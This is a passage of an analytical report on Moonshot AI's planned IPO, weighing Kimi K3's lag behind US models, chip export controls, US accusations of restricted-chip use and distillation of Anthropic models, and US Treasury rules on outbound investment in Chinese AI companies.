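The length of the delay depends partly on what the tests cover. Chinese developers have concentrated on coding and office tasks, which they can sell, and the delays are longer in cybersecurity and visual reasoning. Moonshot has also said it doesn't want to release open weights that extend the limits of AI hacking, so some of its delay in cybersecurity may be intentional.

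The measured gap probably also depends on whether the test questions are public. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to a familiar test without meaning to cheat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The jump from three points to 12 on Artificial Analysis' index fits this pattern, but the firm changed too much at once to isolate the private questions as the cause. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase is a good counterexample to the pattern.

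Researchers also differ on which closed models to count. Raschka includes only those the public can use. Epoch's cybersecurity index includes Claude Mythos Preview, an April model that scored 165, which widens the closed models' lead over GLM-5.3.

The percentages in China Daily's article are the least informative figures, because a gap of "3 percent" means little unless the reader knows the test, its scale and the date. K3.1 Pro was 5 percent below the leader on the October version of the Intelligence Index, 21 percent below on version 5 and 8 percent below on the Progress Index in December.

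Kimi trails the leading US models by about three months in general ability and about five months in cybersecurity, according to the best current estimates. Both estimates compare Kimi with models that other companies have disclosed.

### From a small gap to a high share price

The articles that put K3's test results next to the IPO seldom explain why a good score should make the shares valuable. The full argument needs several steps:

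1. Kimi performs nearly as well as the best US models.
2. Customers will pay well for a model that is nearly as good.
3. They will buy it from Moonshot and not from a competitor.
4. Moonshot will stay about this close for years.
5. The profits will be large enough to justify about $50 billion.

The test results support the claim about performance, at least for coding and office work. They provide much less information about Moonshot's Chinese competitors, several of which had overtaken K3 before K3.1 Pro appeared. A small gap between China and the United States could therefore benefit Chinese AI companies without making Moonshot worth more than the others. The claim about profits depends on accounts that Moonshot has not published.

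Whether a delay of a few months matters to customers depends on the task. K3.1 Pro is roughly as capable as the best model on sale on 1 September, which businesses were paying for at the time. A company that uses AI to sort invoices or answer routine questions has little reason to pay more for a better model if an older one does the job well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread fastest in this kind of repetitive automation.

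Small differences in accuracy matter more in long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. On tasks with 20 steps that must all succeed, the first model finishes 82 percent and the second 67 percent. A customer who pays a programmer to fix the failures may prefer the better model even at a much higher price.

Epoch's researchers found something similar when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as data analysis and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough, but that the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks. They don't name the open-weight models, and the test came too early to include K3.1 Pro, so it is only indirect evidence about Kimi.

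K3 was already more than three months behind the leading US models by August, so Moonshot's reported sales that month suggest that many customers can tolerate the delay. Some of them, however, may only have been trying out a new model.

The step about staying close for years is the weakest. 佘 writes that K3 cut the delay from more than a year to about four months, but Epoch had already measured an average of four months in May, before K3 came out. Raschka's figures don't show a steady narrowing either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best result, was 64 days behind this November, only a week closer than Meta's model. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap narrowed. It was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July, but AISI reported in December that it had since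 "broadly held".

Open models have nearly caught up before, then fallen behind again. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 points against 95.5 on tests from that period. A month later, by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's next model trailed by more than four months because OpenAI and others had moved on to more capable models. Another Interconnects essay describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

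Moonshot would still have a large market if it stayed three months behind the US leaders, as long as customers' needs grew more slowly than the models improved. But US labs have more money and computing power for training new models, and Interconnects suggests they may gain a further advantage by training on feedback from their many users. US officials and companies also accuse Moonshot of copying American models. If they are right, Moonshot's pace may depend on access to those models, which they can restrict.

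The delay will probably have changed by the time of the IPO. If K3.1 Pro is still Moonshot's best model when the company sells its shares in March 2027, it will be at least six months behind by Raschka's method. At its usual pace, Moonshot will more likely have a successor by then, and investors will have to judge the company on a model that nobody outside it has tested yet.

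## Chip export controls and the accusations against Moonshot

Moonshot needs computing power to train its next model and to run the current one for paying customers. The best AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government limits which of them Chinese companies can get. On 22 July 2026, six weeks before Moonshot's reported filing, a White House official accused the company of evading those limits and of copying an American model. If he is right, Moonshot may not be able to make its next models the way it made K3.

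### What the chip rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, grades AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly how many trillion calculations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the GB300, have more than twice that.

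Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered sales of the H200 and similar chips to customers in China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must certify that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. For more powerful chips, BIS refuses licences by default. News reports usually call this a ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, which is roughly accurate in practice.

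A Chinese company also needs a licence if it buys through a subsidiary abroad. The bureau introduced this requirement in November 2023, and the Biden administration moved part of it into a broader rule in January 2025. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the broader rule, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. The bureau confirmed that it did in a memo of 31 May 2026, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

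The policy on H200s is stricter for overseas subsidiaries than for China itself. The bureau might let Moonshot buy them for a data centre in Beijing, but by default it would refuse the same purchase by a Moonshot subsidiary in Singapore.

Renting chips is a separate question because the Chinese company never receives them. A Thai firm could buy Nvidia servers, keep them in Thailand and let a customer in Beijing use them over the internet. Until November 2026, no general US rule clearly required a licence for this.

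The bureau closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

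*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and US-based companies can still ship chips to their own sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if they file monthly reports. Other buyers in those five countries now need a licence because the US government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

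| What a Chinese company might do | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell chips for use in China | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Same |
| Buy H200s for use in China | Licence needed, case by case since January | Same |
| Buy either through a foreign subsidiary | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Same |
| Rent Blackwell chips abroad on a large scale | No clear licence requirement | Supplier needs a licence |
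| Rent a small number abroad | No clear licence requirement | Allowed below 12 million TPP per data centre, but new chips for the five countries need a licence |

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million TPP (total processing performance) with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that ratio, 12 million TPP is about 760 H200-class chips, or a few hundred Blackwell chips.

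The new limit would hurt Moonshot's training more than its service to customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for every token of text. Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If an H200 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, 760 of them would need almost four months to train K2. K3 is much larger, and Moonshot has been releasing a model about every three months. But the same 760 chips could supply 11 of the 64-chip systems Moonshot recommends for running K3. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis likewise thinks Chinese labs may train at home and serve customers from abroad.

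### The servers in Thailand

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusations in a post on X. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*.

"Acquired" is the more serious of the two verbs. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries bought GB300 servers, the seller needed a licence that the bureau would almost certainly have refused. US rules also forbid buyers to take goods they know were exported illegally. "Accessed" could describe a rental, and in July 2026 it was not clear that renting from a Thai company broke any rule.

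Kratsios also qualified his claim more than some of the coverage did, writing "likely" and referring to "its AI models" rather than K3. The headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) dropped both qualifications. A week later, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* said he had accused the company of training K3 on restricted chips.

The passages that news organisations quoted from Kratsios did not include the number of servers, the seller or any dates. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Moonshot still had not responded a week later. Stan reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Huang has a commercial interest in selling more chips, and his opinion about policy is not evidence of whether Moonshot had the servers.

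The claim about Thailand became more plausible in November. Two people told The Information that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the US announced its new rule, according to *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot was therefore seeking similar access in a neighbouring market, but the deal doesn't support the claim that it acquired its own servers. The public still has only Kratsios's word for that.

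### The distillation claims

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build a competitor. The company also does not offer its models in China, so a Chinese lab would have to use resellers or disguised accounts to reach them.

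Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", and said it did so to develop K3, Reuters reported. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop.

Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates allowed it. K3 came out about a month after Fable, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A month is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough to collect answers from Fable and use them in the last stage of training, when developers teach an almost finished model to write code,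 use tools and carry out long tasks. The dates therefore make it unlikely that Fable contributed to most of K3's training, but they don't rule out the accusation.

Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, before it released Fable. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million (about a fifth) to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that Moonshot had concentrated on coding, data analysis and tool use, and had later tried to reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning. It had linked the accounts to Moonshot partly because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

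Anthropic can see the traffic on its own systems, so it is in a good position to know. But it competes with Moonshot and campaigns for tighter chip controls, and it did not publish the records outsiders would need to check its count. Its account makes Kratsios's claim more believable because it describes similar behaviour by the same company a few months earlier, but it can't confirm that Moonshot distilled Fable.

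Even 3.4 million exchanges are a small amount of text for training a language model. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05 percent of the text it used to train K2. But developers use much less data in the final stage of training, where a few billion tokens of good worked examples could noticeably improve a model. Distillation could have saved Moonshot months of work on particular skills, but it could not have replaced the long, expensive main training run.

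Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information at the launch that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese developers were only learning from US models. K3 had just topped one of Arena's coding rankings, ahead of Fable 5. The ranking is suggestive but doesn't show how Moonshot trained K3, since a model that learned partly from Fable could still beat it at some tasks after further training.

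The State Department had argued the opposite in an April cable, The Standard reported. The cable said that models developed through covert distillation appear comparable to the original on selected tests but lack its full performance. K3's uneven results fit that description, but they would also fit any model tuned mainly for coding and office work.

### What the US government has done

*Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the US government was investigating both accusations. The government has published no findings, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot, put it on a trade blacklist or charged it with a crime.

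Kratsios had been pursuing Chinese distillation since at least April, when he wrote a memo about such campaigns, according to the security association ASIS International. In July he called distillation in general vital to open AI development and objected only to covert copying of American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models as a whole. President Trump went further after K3's launch and threatened to block American access to Chinese AI, according to the German broadcaster DW.

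The chip rules would do little to stop distillation. They cover chips, servers and related technology, not the answers a model gives to a paying customer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also removed the Biden administration's control on AI model weights. Anthropic could sue over its terms of use, or the government could write a new rule.

Commerce has acted against companies that may have supplied chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that on 23 November the department moved to add the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to its Entity List. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. American companies cannot sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*,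 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It is not publicly known whether any of the seven had dealings with Moonshot.

Moonshot already can't legally buy Blackwell chips, so a similar Entity List designation would hurt it mainly by restricting purchases that are still possible. The company would probably lose any chance of buying H200s, and American suppliers would need licences to sell it less sensitive technology too.

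### Whether the controls failed

Many people took K3 as proof that the chip controls do not work. Bloomberg reported in July that K3's debut was hailed as evidence that Chinese labs could keep pace with US ones despite export curbs. DW wrote that K3 matched or beat Claude in some tests with "far less computing power".

If Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained its models on GB300s, K3 is not evidence that a Chinese lab can do without the best American chips. It would be evidence that Moonshot wanted those chips badly enough to risk breaking US rules. If he is wrong and Moonshot used only older or Chinese chips, K3 is a much stronger argument that the controls achieve little.

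Whether the controls have worked also depends on what they are for. The November rule's stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A company can be hindered and still produce a good model. K3 was about three months behind the best US models in general ability. If officials hoped to keep Chinese labs years behind, they have failed so far. If officials hoped to slow the labs down, K3 should be compared with the model Moonshot could have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, which nobody can measure.

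Moonshot's shortage of computing power after the launch suggests the opposite. It stopped accepting new users within three days, when demand was highest, and so gave up income just before its IPO. A company with $3.5 billion in new money would normally buy more chips.

The shortage is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies everywhere run out of capacity after a popular launch. Moonshot also did in March 2024, when it was much smaller. Prices are better evidence because they reflect whether Chinese buyers in general struggle to get Nvidia chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that in November the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Downing also reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business on its overseas cloud partners, and that the cards Chinese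 companies may legally buy were running short. Buyers would not pay a surging black-market price if they could easily get the same chips another way, so the controls do seem to make computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies.

Export controls have not kept restricted Nvidia chips out of China altogether. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that restricted chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up there. If each chip and its share of the server and cooling use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The estimate comes from a single research firm, but even a quarter of that number would be too many for a few people to smuggle in their luggage. Johnson writes that press reports link Megaspeed alone to $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

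Weak enforcement therefore explains a good deal, but the rules also had a gap. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. How much of the blame belongs to enforcement depends partly on a legal dispute over earlier rentals. The new rule includes claims about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If some of those rentals already needed licences, as the bureau claims, then it failed to enforce its own rules; if not, the rentals were legal and the rules were at fault.

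The November rule should be a better test of the controls than K3 was, although it had been in force for only about two weeks by early December. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that suppliers or customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. The rule has already affected Moonshot directly, as its cancelled Indonesian deal shows. Any effect on its models will take longer to appear, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, before the rule existed.

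### What $3 billion to $5 billion could buy

Moonshot's IPO could pay for a lot of computing. The table assumes the company spends all the money on one kind of chip, which it would not do. The prices are round-number assumptions. The last column converts each total into H200s by peak speed, counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H200s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.8.

| Use of the money | Assumed price per chip | Chips for $3 billion | Chips for $5 billion | H200 equivalents |
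|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent Blackwell chips abroad for three years | $5 an hour | 23,000 | 38,000 | 57,000 to 95,000 |
| Buy H200s for use in China | $50,000, installed | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| Buy Ascend 910Cs | $22,000, installed | 136,000 | 227,000 | 109,000 to 182,000 |

Each option gives Moonshot on the order of 100,000 H200s. The differences between the rows mean little, since prices could easily be off by half. The rental price includes electricity and a building, but the purchase prices do not. Chinese chips also tend to fall further short of their peak speed because their software is less mature.

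For training alone, 100,000 H200s would be a lot. By the same rule of thumb, they could repeat K2's main training run in about a day. Moonshot would use most of them for experiments, larger models and, above all, answering customers. The biggest American companies still have far more. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre services company, likens the largest number of H200s that the January rule might let into China to OpenAI's entire computing capacity in late 2025. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts that number at about 890,000, so Moonshot's IPO money would buy roughly a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had then.

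Moonshot may find it harder to get the chips than to pay for them. To rent 23,000 Blackwell chips without anyone needing a licence under the new threshold, it would have to spread them over about 70 unconnected data centres. That might work for serving customers, but not for training a large model. The Indonesian deal was probably over the threshold too. At $5 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 1,100 Blackwell chips for three years, several times what the threshold allows in one data centre.

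H200s look like the best legal option, if Moonshot can get a licence. It would need between 7 and 11 percent of the 890,000 chips that IAPS estimates for all of China, and would compete for them with much larger buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent. The US government could also refuse a licence to a company that the White House has publicly accused of stealing, even without blacklisting it.

Chinese chips need no American licence, but Huawei can't make enough of them. It planned to produce about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but China's supply of the special memory they need would cover at most 300,000, according to Introl. A $5 billion order would take three quarters of those 300,000 chips. Moonshot would have to spread such a purchase over several years or split the money among all three sources.

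The prospectus should help investors judge this, because Moonshot will have to describe its suppliers and legal risks. The timing is awkward because Moonshot's overseas data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, and at the median pace the exchange would send the company its hearing bundle letter later that month.

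## Whether US rules leave investment in Moonshot open

The chip rules limit what Moonshot can do with money from an IPO. On 4 September, Constantin argued in The Next Web that Washington had restricted advanced chips to slow companies like Moonshot, but that the policy had failed because "the constraint was applied to hardware and the money was left alone". She added that Western banks were now underwriting the listing.

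She is right about the chips, but her claim about the banks is slightly premature. Her claim about capital is wrong about US law in general, though it is nearly right about an IPO.

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, not capital. The US Treasury runs a separate programme for investment, which had been in force for 20 months when Constantin wrote. Seven weeks later, the same outlet published Stan's (2026) *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, which covered Treasury's plan to extend the programme.

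### The rules in force since January 2025

Outbound investment rules restrict which foreign companies US persons may invest in. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The current rules are known as Part 850, after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations, and carry out an order President Biden issued in August 2023. They took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover private investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum computing or AI.

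Part 850 bans some AI investments and only requires investors to report others. Which requirement applies depends mainly on how many calculations the Chinese company used to train a model. The US Treasury's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, sets the thresholds.

| Calculations used in training | What the rule means for a US investor |
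|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | No duty, unless the model is meant for certain sensitive uses |
| More than 10²³ | Must report the investment |
| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ | May not invest |

Investors required to report a deal must do so within 30 days of completing it, but they don't need permission. The ban covers investment in any company that builds AI for military use or mass surveillance, whatever the size of its models.

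Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, enough to make investments in Moonshot reportable. That is 30 times the reporting threshold and a little under a third of the threshold for the ban.

K3's training compute is harder to estimate. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so if nearly all of its 2.8 trillion parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion are active per token. The parts of the model that process every token would raise that number. The table multiplies three possible active parameter counts by three possible amounts of training text, assuming six calculations per active parameter per token. Results are in units of 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban applies to values above 10.

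| Active parameters | 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2 | 25 trillion tokens | 35 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 4.7 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 75 billion | 7.0 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| 100 billion | 9.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 |

K3 is therefore close to the threshold and probably over it. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Moonshot also trained K3 on long practice tasks, which required more computing. But the estimate is rough, and an error of a factor of two could put K3 below the threshold. K3.1 Pro is more likely to be over it, because Moonshot made that model by training K3 further.

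Part 850 calls for investors to make a reasonable inquiry, so a US fund could not rely on ignorance alone. It would have to ask Moonshot how much computing the company had used and decide whether to believe the answer.

Investors notified Treasury of about 100 chip and AI investments in the first 21 months under these rules, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This count excludes investors who stayed away. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), a machine-written news digest, reports that Treasury fined an American company $200,000 in July for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. If the digest is right, Treasury is willing to pursue quite small deals.

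### The exception for listed shares

The law firm Davis Polk noted in 2024 that the proposed rules largely targeted the "intangible benefits" of American investment, such as management expertise, prestige and know-how, "rather than capital alone". Someone who buys a few of a start-up's shares through a broker doesn't help it recruit engineers or find customers, as a venture capitalist might.

Part 850 exempts securities publicly traded on an exchange in any country. The exemption applies only if the investor gets no rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

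IPOs fit this exception awkwardly because investors agree to buy shares before those shares trade. Treasury declined to address this when it wrote the regulations, but did so in guidance published on 23 December 2025. Whether a purchase is exempt depends on the settlement date, when the shares change hands, according to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026). If an American investor signs an agreement before the listing and receives the shares afterwards, the purchase is exempt. The same applies to unsold shares that a bank takes under a standby underwriting agreement.

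Many large Hong Kong offerings have cornerstone investors, who commit before the sale opens to buying a fixed amount and usually hold the shares for at least six months. Treasury did not mention them in its answer. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) concludes that the answer appears to let Americans take this role, provided they don't acquire the shares before the listing.

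Share certificates in a Hong Kong IPO normally become valid at 8 a.m. on the listing day, and trading starts at 9. That order could matter, so a cautious American fund would presumably want its documents to state that it acquires the shares only once they are listed.

Treasury also relaxed its position on the right to nominate directors. Chinese law lets shareholders with as little as 1 percent of a company propose a candidate for the board. Hong Kong's threshold is 2.5 percent, McDermott Will & Schulte reports. Treasury used to regard this right as more than a standard protection, so an American fund could lose the exemption just by buying enough shares. Treasury now accepts the right if all similar shareholders have it. A fund that can appoint a director without a shareholder vote still doesn't qualify for the exemption.

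This change helps Moonshot because its move to the mainland made the listing company subject to Chinese company law. At a $50 billion valuation, one percent of Moonshot would cost about $500 million, so the problem would have affected only very large investors.

### Four ways to take part

Suppose an American fund wants to invest $100 million in Moonshot's private round before the IPO. The exception for listed shares doesn't apply because the shares are not yet listed. If K3 took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the fund may not invest. If it took fewer, the fund may invest but must tell Treasury.

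The fund couldn't avoid this by investing through a foreign subsidiary, since Part 850 also covers foreign companies that US persons control. An American partner at a Singapore firm may not direct a deal that the rules would forbid an American firm to make. The rules restrict passive investors less. An American pension fund may invest in a foreign venture fund if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the venture fund agrees by contract not to use the pension fund's money for deals the rules cover.

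If the American fund waits for the IPO and receives its shares after they are listed, it can buy $100 million of them without notifying Treasury. Moonshot would receive the same $100 million as in the private round and could buy just as much computing with it, though it would get the money a few months later and have to publish a prospectus first.

The exception applies whether a purchase pays Moonshot or another investor. A fund that buys Moonshot's shares on the exchange a week after the listing is therefore exempt too, although the $100 million goes to whoever sold the shares and Moonshot receives nothing. Moonshot still benefits indirectly, because strong demand raises the share price, which lets it raise more money in a later sale.

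Part 850 does not restrict an American bank from managing the sale, which is a service, as long as the bank acquires no shares. Sidley notes that Treasury had already given this guidance when it issued the rules. If the offering sells poorly and the bank has to take the leftover shares, the standby underwriting answer applies. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America can therefore lawfully do the jobs Bloomberg reported they had. If either invested its own money in the private round, it would be in the same position as the fund.

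Constantin's description of US policy fits three of these cases but not the private round. The US rules may be one reason Moonshot's investors are mainly Chinese, though Chinese regulators have also made investing in such companies less attractive to foreign funds.

Moonshot's restructuring could cause trouble for any Americans who bought its offshore shares before 2025, when they were free to do so. If they now exchange those shares for shares in the mainland company, or for a stake in the joint venture that Moonshot planned for its dollar funds, the exchange looks like a new acquisition of an unlisted Chinese AI company. Part 850 covers joint ventures as well as share purchases. Treasury might accept that an investor who ends up with the same stake hasn't made a new investment, but an investor would want to check before signing.

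The exception would also cover H shares that Moonshot sells after listing, because Treasury exempts new shares that are interchangeable with ones already trading. A shares in Shanghai probably wouldn't count as interchangeable, because they would have a different identification number and trade in a separate market. An American who wanted to buy them in a Shanghai IPO would have to rely on the purchase settling after the shares list, as in Hong Kong.

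### When Treasury blocked a Hong Kong AI listing to Americans

Treasury can bar US persons from buying a company's publicly traded securities even if Part 850 allows the purchase. It does this by adding the company to a separate list of those it links to China's military or surveillance industries.

In December 2021, Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that makes facial-recognition software, to this list when the company was about to price its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and listed on 30 December, less than three weeks after Treasury's decision. It raised about $740 million at the bottom of its price range, with help from Chinese state-backed investors.

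Moonshot's position is different because it sells a general-purpose chatbot and programming tools. But the US government has already accused it of stealing American technology, and Treasury could add it to the list without writing a new regulation. If Treasury did so after the prospectus was published, Moonshot and its banks would have to decide quickly whether to delay the sale or go ahead without American investors.

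The COINS Act, the December 2025 law behind Treasury's new proposal, also authorises the president to impose targeted sanctions on certain people and companies connected to China, according to Latham & Watkins. These people and companies must knowingly have significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. The president does not have to use this power, and nothing published about Moonshot clearly places it in either sector.

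### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Biden's programme had rested on emergency powers, so a later president could have withdrawn it. The law firm Steptoe describes the Act as mainly a way to give the programme a statutory basis. Congress also expanded the programme to cover supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended it beyond China to countries such as Russia and Iran.

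The Act left most of the detail to Treasury and gave it 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations. The regulations may amend, replace or end Part 850, but Treasury must first ask for public comment and must give investors reasonable time to comply, according to Covington (2025).

Treasury published its proposal, called Part 851, on 22 October 2026 and set 7 December as the deadline for comments. For AI, the proposal would replace the two levels with one ban. It would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

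The thresholds would disappear because AI is changing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. For example, if Moonshot's estimate of K3's efficiency gains over K2 is right, a company could stay below 10²⁵ and still build a much better model than the threshold's designers had in mind. A flat ban also saves investors from estimating a number that only the developer knows.

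The proposed definition covers far more companies, though. Rhodium Group writes that it includes anything that runs on a model, such as humanoid robots, drones and self-driving cars. It could restrict US investment in a Chinese start-up with a small model for sorting parcels as much as investment in Moonshot.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much Treasury's proposed rule would change. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, describes the changes to the covered technologies and countries as "modest" but counts the AI restrictions among the most significant. Rhodium Group considers the prohibitions unusually broad for an administration that has otherwise preferred to make deals. Rhodium's description seems better for AI companies in general, but the change may be small for Moonshot because K3 has probably already put private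 investments in the company under the existing ban.

The proposal would also cover more companies that have moved abroad. Treasury could treat a business as Chinese, wherever its headquarters are, if a Chinese person can direct its management or if its main activities are in China. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, which had moved to Singapore, because Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American venture firm's investment in the company. Moonshot never left Beijing, so returning to its old Cayman structure wouldn't have helped its American investors.

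Another provision would ban deals that would otherwise only have to be reported, if the company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This would change nothing for an AI developer like Moonshot, since the ban would already apply.

### Listed shares under the new proposal

Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that Part 851 would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The US Treasury says the proposal keeps definitions from Part 850 where the Act allows. An exception for shares already trading on an exchange will therefore probably survive.

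It is less certain that IPO shares would still qualify. "Stock purchases" could mean only shares bought on an exchange, or also those an investor orders in an IPO and receives after the listing. The generous answer from December 2025 is an interpretation of Part 850. Treasury could apply it to Part 851 too, but it would need to say so. Latham & Watkins noted that the Act indicated changes to which transactions would be exempt, so some details may not carry over.

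A ban on underwriting services would be a much larger departure, because both the old rules and the proposal cover acquiring an interest in a company. A bank does not acquire one by advising and finding buyers. The risk for a bank is that it might have to buy shares itself.

| Case | Part 850, now in force | Part 851, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| US fund joins the pre-IPO round | Banned if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations; otherwise reportable | Banned for any AI developer |
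| Same fund receives IPO shares after listing | Exempt, with ordinary shareholder rights | Probably exempt, if Treasury keeps its 2025 interpretation |
| US fund buys on the exchange | Exempt, with ordinary shareholder rights | Exempt, according to the Associated Press |
| US bank manages the sale | Allowed; leftover shares exempt if settled after listing | Services probably still allowed; leftover shares raise the same question as IPO shares |

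If Treasury excluded IPO allotments from the exception, American funds could still buy shares on the first day of trading. Moonshot would lose them as direct buyers, but other investors might order extra shares in the IPO, hoping to sell them to the Americans a few hours later. A narrow exception would therefore reduce American funding less than its wording suggests, unless Treasury also restricted purchases on the exchange.

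### A listing before or after 13 March

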